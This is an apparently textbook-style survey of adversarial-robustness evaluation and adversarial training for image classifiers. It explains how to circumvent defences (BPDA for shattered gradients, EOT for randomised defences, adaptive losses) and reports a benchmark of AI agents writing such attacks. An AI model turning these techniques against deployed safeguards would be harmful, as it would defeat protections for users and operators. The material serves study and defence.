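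The best argument for modelling the game is that leaving it out still requires an assumption about the attacker. Brückner and Scheffer's model with uneven margins reduces to the ordinary SVM when $\rho_S$ becomes infinite. Using an ordinary SVM as a spam filter therefore amounts to assuming that spammers would never change a word. Expressing that assumption as a value of $\rho_S$ makes it easy to see and dispute.

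## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right whatever allowed change an attacker makes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore run an attack and count the inputs the classifier still gets right. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of those inputs. A high score can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak, and most of the work in a good test goes into finding out which.

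Random trials are a poor substitute for an attack because they can miss rare faults that an attacker would search for. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

A sound test has five steps:

1. State the threat model.
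2. Run standard attacks.
3. Look for signs that gradient masking has misled those attacks.
4. Write an adaptive attack.
5. Report the worst result for each input.

Carlini and colleagues give a much longer checklist but warn readers not to follow it mindlessly. A useless defence could probably pass every item, and some of the strongest defences fail a few.

### Stating the threat model

A claim about a defence should be precise enough for a stranger to refute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, offer a model: 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. (On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, 0.031 is about 8/255.)

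The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which allows only the key to be secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

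A threat model shouldn't limit the attacker's computing time. If an adversarial example takes one second to find against one defence and ten seconds against another, Athalye and colleagues would call the two defences equally robust.

The threat model also limits which attacks can refute a claim of robustness. If a defence is claimed to be robust to $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, fooling it with a larger change, or with one measured in another norm, doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

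### Running the standard attacks

PGD is the usual starting point, and most mistakes with it involve its settings. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect a white-box attack to need between 100 and 1,000 steps. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack succeed on more inputs, the original number was too low. Carlini and colleagues also recommend using at least ten random starting points and different kinds of attack, since two versions of PGD are likely to fail on the same inputs. At least one attack should work without gradients, and another should use adversarial examples made on a similar, undefended model.

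AutoAttack removes most of these choices. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning. They run in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to change:

- **APGD with the usual loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
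- **APGD with a different loss**, described below, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack**, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries for each input.

The second attack is there because the usual loss can go flat for a trivial reason. Take a network that gives an image logits of 2, 1 and 0, and multiply all its logits by 1,000. Every label stays the same. The probabilities, however, become 1, 0 and 0 to the precision of the computer, so the loss and its gradient are both exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein replace the loss with the difference of logits ratio:

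$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{t_1 - t_3}$$

Here $c$ is the logit of the correct class, $w$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. In the example, the loss equals −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a version adapted to target classes. The scaling problem occurred in one published CIFAR-10 model, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

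Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, not a conclusive one.

### Signs that the test is faulty

Gradient masking leaves traces in the results. Athalye and colleagues list five, each of which would be impossible if the attacks were working properly.

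- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attacker could have stopped after one step, so a worse result means that the search got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The extra knowledge has made the attack worse, so the gradient must be pointing the wrong way.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** The examples exist, so the gradient attack should have found them.
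- **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.
- **Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.** The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing black-box and white-box attacks image by image, because a white-box attack can have a higher average success rate and still fail on many inputs where a gradient-free attack succeeds.

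Less formal warning signs are also worth investigating. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, were suspicious of a paper in which PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss function and over 32% with another common one, because the two normally differ by only a few points. They found that the paper's code omitted the step that takes the sign of the gradient, so the attack hardly changed the input when the model was confident.

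A test with none of these signs can still be wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) argues that checks for such signs catch only gross errors, and adds an active test that runs the attack in a setting where adversarial examples are known to exist. If the attack finds none there, it is too weak, and its failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

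An attack's loss curve may also be a poor guide to how robust a defence is. In a single small study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD against small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The loss curves and the steadiness of the gradient looked much alike in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

### Three ways to lose a gradient, and how to get it back

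Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from how a defence is built. They distinguish three kinds, and attackers have a standard way around each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Software calculates a gradient by running the network forwards to get the loss, then working backwards through the layers and multiplying their derivatives together. If one layer's derivative is zero, the product is zero.

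Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.25, and the loss is four times the rounded value of one pixel. A pixel value of 0.30 rounds to 0.25 and gives a loss of 1. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can get a nonzero gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the pixel had not been rounded. The gradient is then 4, so the attacker raises the pixel. With a budget of 0.1, the pixel reaches 0.40, which rounds to 0.50 and doubles the loss.

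In general, if a defence applies a cleaning step $g$ that returns roughly what it received, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

For other steps, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations. The attack works better if the forward pass still uses the original step. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another became many times weaker. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA suits steps that are almost differentiable and is not a general solution for others.

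**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices while classifying. The gradient from one run describes only that run. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is +0.2, and the randomness adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. A single run then gives either +1.2 or −0.8, and the sign is right only half the time. If the attacker averages 100 runs, the sign is right about 97% of the time. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT:

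$$\text{estimated gradient} = \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)}{n}$$

where each $r_i$ is a fresh draw of the randomness. The averaging has to happen at every step of the attack. Restarting the attack several times, with a single draw at each step, is usually not enough.

Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off random neurons in each run, failed against an attack adapted to its randomness. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each one, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Random defences also make it less clear what counts as a successful attack, since the same image can get different labels on different runs. Even when the attackers counted only images that the network misclassified in all ten runs, accuracy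 was below 10%.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies, for instance to make an image gradually more typical. The backward pass multiplies together one derivative per iteration. Over 100 iterations, the gradient shrinks to about $10^{-30}$ of its original size if each derivative is 0.5, and grows by a factor of about $4\times10^{17}$ if each is 1.5.

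The attacker can get around this by reparameterisation. They find a smooth function $h$ whose outputs the loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and search over $z$ instead of over pixels. If the loop moves every image onto some set of typical images, then $h$ should generate only images from that set. The attacker can then leave the loop out of the calculation and use ordinary gradients.

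### Writing the adaptive attack

These techniques restore a gradient, but the attacker still has to decide what to maximise. Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper and code, wrote down reasons why the original test might have missed something, and tried the simplest attack first. Their final attacks were always simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers, and as close as possible to plain gradient descent with a well-chosen loss. A complicated attack is hard to debug because its failure can have many causes.

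In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020), Tramèr et al. attacked the whole defence at once where they could. If a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two it really depended on. They also insisted that a higher loss should always mean a better attack, which often wasn't true of the tests they examined.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined has a separate detector for each class. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is low. They first expected it to withstand attack. Its designers had written an adaptive attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 1. A change that raises both by 3 increases the attacker's loss from 1 to 4 but doesn't change the label. Another change that brings the scores to 2 and 2.5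 flips the label but increases the loss only to 2.5. An attacker who maximises this loss would therefore choose the first change, even though only the second flips the label.

The replacement raised one wrong class's score relative to all the others until it was the highest, and repeated this for every wrong class. With the system set to reject 5% of genuine images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Further steps and restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point, which is one reason to think the new figure is close to the true value.

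No fixed list of attacks is enough to test a defence against an attacker who knows it, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had also been tested with AutoAttack. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of them, while the attacks Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand broke both completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject inputs.

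### Reporting the worst result for each input

An attacker needs only one attack to work on a given input and can choose it afterwards. The score should therefore be

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\,\min_{a}\, c(a(x))$$

where $c$ is 1 if the model still classifies the attacked input $a(x)$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that among ten images, attack A fools images 1 to 4 and attack B fools images 4 to 8. Separately, they leave accuracies of 60% and 50%. Only images 9 and 10 survive both, so the correct figure is 20%. A paper that lists the attacks in separate rows and quotes the lowest row would report 50%.

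An evaluation should report clean accuracy alongside this number. If the defence can refuse to answer, the evaluation should also report how many genuine inputs it rejects at different thresholds, because a system that rejects everything would otherwise look perfectly robust.

### What happened when outsiders ran the test

Three groups of researchers have re-tested published defences on a large scale. The earliest study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), covered detectors, which try to flag adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner attacked the ten methods in the first seven papers to propose such detectors, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, who knew its design but not its parameters, and who knew everything.

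Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Others did very well until the attacker adapted. Grosse and colleagues, for example, retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, this detector caught 98.5% of the examples made by an unaware attacker. An attacker who targeted the retrained network succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

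Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The other two, whose claims held up, were adversarial training, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and a variant of it that had claimed much less robustness.

A defence can still fail after its designers have tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from major conferences, almost all of which had been tested with an adaptive attack, and broke all thirteen. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

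| Re-evaluation | Defences tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors | 5 added no robustness, 3 added a little, 2 helped only on simple datasets |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defences from one conference | 6 broken completely, 1 partly, 2 kept their claimed accuracy |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences from three conferences | All 13 fell well below their claimed accuracy |

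Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so breaking all thirteen does not establish a failure rate for the whole field. But they fixed the list before testing and reported every case. The nine defences from 2018 come closer to a full count of one conference's defences. The defences in both studies had passed peer review, which evidently did little to catch their weaknesses.

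The designers' usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The better attacks needed no new techniques. A more recent re-test, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), also describes the problem as "primarily methodological". Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks had also broken defences of language models.

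Weak tests can also damage a defence that would otherwise have worked. Many designers combine their method with adversarial training and use their own attack to generate the training examples. If that attack is weak, the network learns to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Evaluators have good reason to insist on access to a defence's code and trained weights. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defences in the 2018 study took five times as long as attacking them.

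### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares many defences using the same test. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves rather than relying on the designers' results. On CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, the budgets are 8/255 for $L_\infty$ and 0.5 for $L_2$. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the $L_\infty$ budget is 4/255.

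Each entry shows clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest accuracy achieved by any attack. It also shows whether the model used extra training data, which gives a clear advantage, and whether AutoAttack flagged its own result as possibly unreliable. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks and are encouraged to do so when a result is flagged.

The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. These features cause the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues exclude such models because no standard attack works reliably on them, and they prefer trustworthy figures to a complete list. They admit that this may bias the ranking. The rule excludes many input-cleaning and randomised defences, so a buyer considering one needs a custom test.

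### Criticism of the standard tests

Several recent papers question how much a score on this leaderboard means. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to its use of a single budget. They tested 30 robust models and found that the ranking depends heavily on the budget. Under $L_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the budget varied. They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against budget, which two of the co-authors, Biggio and Roli, had recommended plotting in 2018.

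They also built new sets of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models not used in the design. When allowed the most queries, the new sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models under $L_1$, 12 under $L_2$ and 10 under $L_\infty$. The margins were small. On a scale where 100% matches the best result from all their attacks combined, AutoAttack scored above 98% on every model under $L_\infty$. AutoAttack therefore seems to come close to the best general-purpose attacks on the kind of models RobustBench admits, and the choice of a single budget is the more serious problem.

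Testing with a single norm is another weakness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, describes a study by Dai and colleagues that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most damaging attack. Carlini and colleagues had already conceded that small changes measured by a norm are a poor match for real threats. They defended the practice because a model that fails this easy test will almost certainly fail harder ones. That is a good reason to reject a defence that fails, but it gives little reason to trust one that passes.

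*VanillaBench* (2026) objects that RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy these models give up compared with ordinary ones.

### Using AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers that proposed a defence. A later benchmark tests whether AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own, could carry out these attacks.

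In a preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the benchmark. They started from 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run, even after several hours of work on each defence. The 46 papers with working code provided 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half the accuracy on the clean ones.

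The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Results on the exercises predicted results on real code poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but on the real implementations they broke 13% and 30%.

The preprint also shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, completed a one-step attack on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, largely because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks.

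These figures come from models that are now well over a year old, and newer ones are far better at programming, so 37% is best treated as a minimum. Even then, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the preprint, so it makes sense to try an agent alongside the standard attacks before paying for an expert. If the agent breaks the defence, anyone can confirm it by checking the altered images, but a failure may be due to an old software library rather than a strong defence.

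## How adversarial training is done

The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong enough to expose real weaknesses and fast enough to run on every batch of training data. Most of the choices below involve a tradeoff between strength and speed.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each input with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

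$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every input, no allowed perturbation could fool the network. But an attack may not find the maximum, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust.

For a linear classifier, the maximum has an exact formula. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and call $y\,w\cdot x$ the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who can move each feature by $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ per feature, so the worst case is

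$$y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the input (1, 0.5), whose true label is +1, a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The absolute weights add up to 3, so the attacker can lower the margin by three times the budget. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker moves the input to (0.7, 0.8) and the margin falls to 0.6, so the predicted label is still right. With a budget of 0.6, the input becomes (0.4, 1.1) and the margin falls to −0.3, so the predicted label is wrong.

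Suppose we train on this example with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, and a learning rate of 1. One update on the attacked input (0.7, 0.8) changes the weights to (2.25, −0.72) and raises the worst-case margin at a budget of 0.3 from 0.6 to 1.0. One update on the clean input raises it only to 0.8. The clean update also increases the sum of the absolute weights to 3.09, which lets the attacker lower the margin further with the same budget, while the adversarial update reduces the sum to 2.96.

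Deep networks have no such formula, so training has to rely on an attack. To test PGD, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, often far apart, but with nearly equal losses and no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. This result doesn't rule out a few isolated perturbations that are far more harmful and very hard to find.

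### The training loop

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the standard procedure as pseudocode. In words, it goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, often 128 of them.
2. Start each image's perturbation $\delta$ at zero or at a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD for the chosen number of steps, leaving the weights alone.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.
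5. Draw the next batch and attack it from scratch.

The attack has to start again each time because the network keeps changing, and a perturbation that fooled an earlier version may no longer work.

The update in step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. This is reasonable in the linear example because the update doesn't change the sign of either weight, so the same perturbation is still the worst one afterwards. More generally, Danskin's theorem allows it if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

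### Choosing the attack and the budget

FGSM, the one-step attack, finds the exact solution to the inner problem if the loss is linear. When the budget is small, a deep network's loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same perturbations as PGD. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with larger budgets had no robustness to PGD.

PGD makes training slow because each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Training with $K$ steps takes about $K+1$ times as long as ordinary training, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, which took about four days on one graphics processor. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times on each batch, because every image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

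Training with more attack steps increases robustness. Shafahi and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100 and tested both with 100-step PGD. The one trained with two steps took 34 hours and had 16.5% robust accuracy, while the one trained with seven steps took 86 hours and had 22.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 67.9% with two steps to 59.9% with seven.

The perturbation budget used in training should come from the threat model. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained did as well or better at smaller budgets, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget. Choosing a very large budget as a precaution can make training fail. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn to classify clean images accurately.

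### TRADES and its weight

The min-max objective gives a defender no direct way to set how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error into two parts: the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across.

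They show with a simple example that the two parts can conflict. Stripes of width $\varepsilon$ alternate between two classes along the line from 0 to 1. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of the next stripe, so an attacker can make it misclassify all of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't raise its error rate.

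Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\max_{x'} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output on the clean image and $f(x')$ its output on the attacked one. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises changes in the output under attack, and the weight $\beta$ (which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$) sets the strength of that penalty. In the striped example, a very small $\beta$ leads to the classifier that relies on the stripes, and a very large $\beta$ leads to the constant classifier.

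The only change to the loop is that the attack now tries to move the network's output away from its prediction on the clean image, rather than away from the correct label. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because, at the clean image, the two outputs are the same and the gradient is zero. The second term of the loss doesn't need labels, so a team can also compute it on unlabelled images.

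Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, using 20-step PGD as the test:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

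### Borrowing examples from other networks

A network trained on its own one-step examples may learn to mask its gradient instead of becoming robust. To avoid this, Tramèr et al. proposed ensemble adversarial training in 2018, which produces a single network despite its name. The defender first trains several other networks and freezes them, then trains the new network on adversarial examples made against both itself and the frozen networks. Changes to the new network's gradient don't affect the examples made against the frozen networks, so the new network has to learn to classify them.

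This helps mainly against transferred attacks. Mądry and colleagues report that white-box PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way. The 2020 survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* lists an error rate of only 7.9% for one such network on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256. The two reports are compatible because the 7.9% was measured against a single-step attack.

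### "Free" and "fast" training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights in ordinary training can also compute the gradient for the pixels, which an attack needs, with almost no extra computation. Their "free" method uses both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation together. One update makes a weak attack, so the method repeats each batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of passes through the data by $m$, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. The perturbation left over from one batch becomes the starting point for the next.

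On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 33.9% with two repeats, 41.2% with four, 46.8% with eight and 46.3% with ten. Training with eight repeats took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for an ordinary network and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training, which reached 45.8% robust accuracy.

Wong and colleagues suspected that repeating batches mattered less than starting the attack from somewhere other than zero. Their "fast" method uses FGSM but starts from a random point within the budget and takes a step of $1.25\varepsilon$, clipping the result so that no pixel changes by more than the budget. In their CIFAR-10 tests, with a budget of 8/255, training with FGSM from a zero start produced a network with 0% accuracy under PGD. With a random start and the $1.25\varepsilon$ step, accuracy was 46.1%, but it fell back to 0% when the step was $2\varepsilon$.

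They also borrowed two techniques from a competition in fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and lower-precision arithmetic. Both matter a lot when comparing the methods.

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, as first published | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |
| "Free", eight repeats, as first published | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
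| Seven-step PGD with the speed tricks | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| "Free", eight repeats, with the speed tricks | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| "Fast" FGSM with the speed tricks | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |

The first two rows come from different networks and somewhat weaker tests, so they are only a rough guide. Still, most of the cut in training time from 4,966 minutes to 12 comes from the speed tricks, which also work for PGD. Wong and colleagues call fast training "as effective" as PGD training, but in their table PGD with the same tricks is 4.6 points more robust. The claim is better supported on MNIST, where they used an exact solver on small networks to prove that 96.8% of test images were safe at a budget of 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

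For a small model, PGD training takes only an hour and avoids most of the problems described next. The faster methods make more sense on large datasets. On ImageNet, fast training took 12 hours on four graphics processors.

### Label leaking

FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. In the linear example, the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second when the label is +1, and does the opposite when it is −1. A deep network can learn to recognise such patterns and infer the label from them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio named this "label leaking" in 2016.

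The symptom is higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones, which makes no sense if the attack is doing harm. One remedy is to calculate the perturbation without the correct label, for example by pushing the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Another is to train with PGD, whose perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

### Catastrophic overfitting

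Wong and colleagues used the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a sudden collapse in one-step training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records a typical case on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone watching only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had become much better.

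Suppose the loss rises as one pixel's value increases by 4 units, then falls back to its original value at 8. With a budget of 8, FGSM steps past the peak to a point where the loss is low, while PGD with steps of 2 stops near the peak. A network can therefore reduce its loss on FGSM examples by giving the loss this shape instead of becoming robust.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far the loss was from linear around an image by comparing the gradient there with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The cosine also collapsed in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified tiny amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08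 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to individual filters.

Researchers disagreed somewhat over why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gave the network more varied examples, covering the whole budget and not just its corners, where every pixel moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD and pushing every perturbation out to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety can't be what matters. They think a random start followed by clipping helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the loss is closer to linear over short distances. Plain FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255 did about as well as the fast method (45.4% against 45.6%, with both stopped early).

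This also explains why a random start only postpones the problem. In their experiments it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Longer training also brings the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th.

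The precaution that takes the least compute is to run PGD on a small batch of training images now and then, and to stop training when accuracy collapses. This preserves some robustness but can leave clean accuracy low. When Wong and colleagues stopped a zero-start run early, the network had 38.9% accuracy under PGD and only 71.1% clean accuracy. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead switches to PGD for a few batches when the collapse appears, then returns to FGSM. The network recovered each time, even without random starts.

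*SORA* (2026) sorts the many other remedies into groups, and these are the main ones still in use:

- **More noise.** N-FGSM starts from larger random noise and leaves out the clipping. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes it alongside several of the methods below.
- **A better starting point.** FGSM-MEP starts each attack from perturbations found in earlier epochs.
- **A changing step size.** Some methods adjust the length of the attack step as training goes on.
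- **A penalty on bending.** GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point disagree. It prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and, in a separate test, over 200 epochs. It makes FGSM training about three times slower, which brings the cost close to that of five-step PGD.

General-purpose ways of keeping weights small are not enough to preserve robustness. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), a network trained with a standard penalty on large weights still lost its robustness late in training. Clipping the weights helped somewhat, but the collapse could return at any point.

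The newest account, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), examines the weights instead of the attack. Pan saved a network every 100 batches through the collapse. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a slow-moving average of the weights, to which each new batch contributed only 0.05%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

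Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, but the network lost about 70–77% of its robust accuracy. Because the loss hardly changes in this direction, training does almost nothing to undo the move. To fix this, Pan resets the weights to their moving average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls too far below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it.

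The reset doesn't work with every one-step method. Pan built it on a training loss that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. It failed with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifted too. After the collapse, Pan measured accuracy against three-step PGD rising to 86%, so checking for collapse during training requires a stronger attack, of about ten steps.

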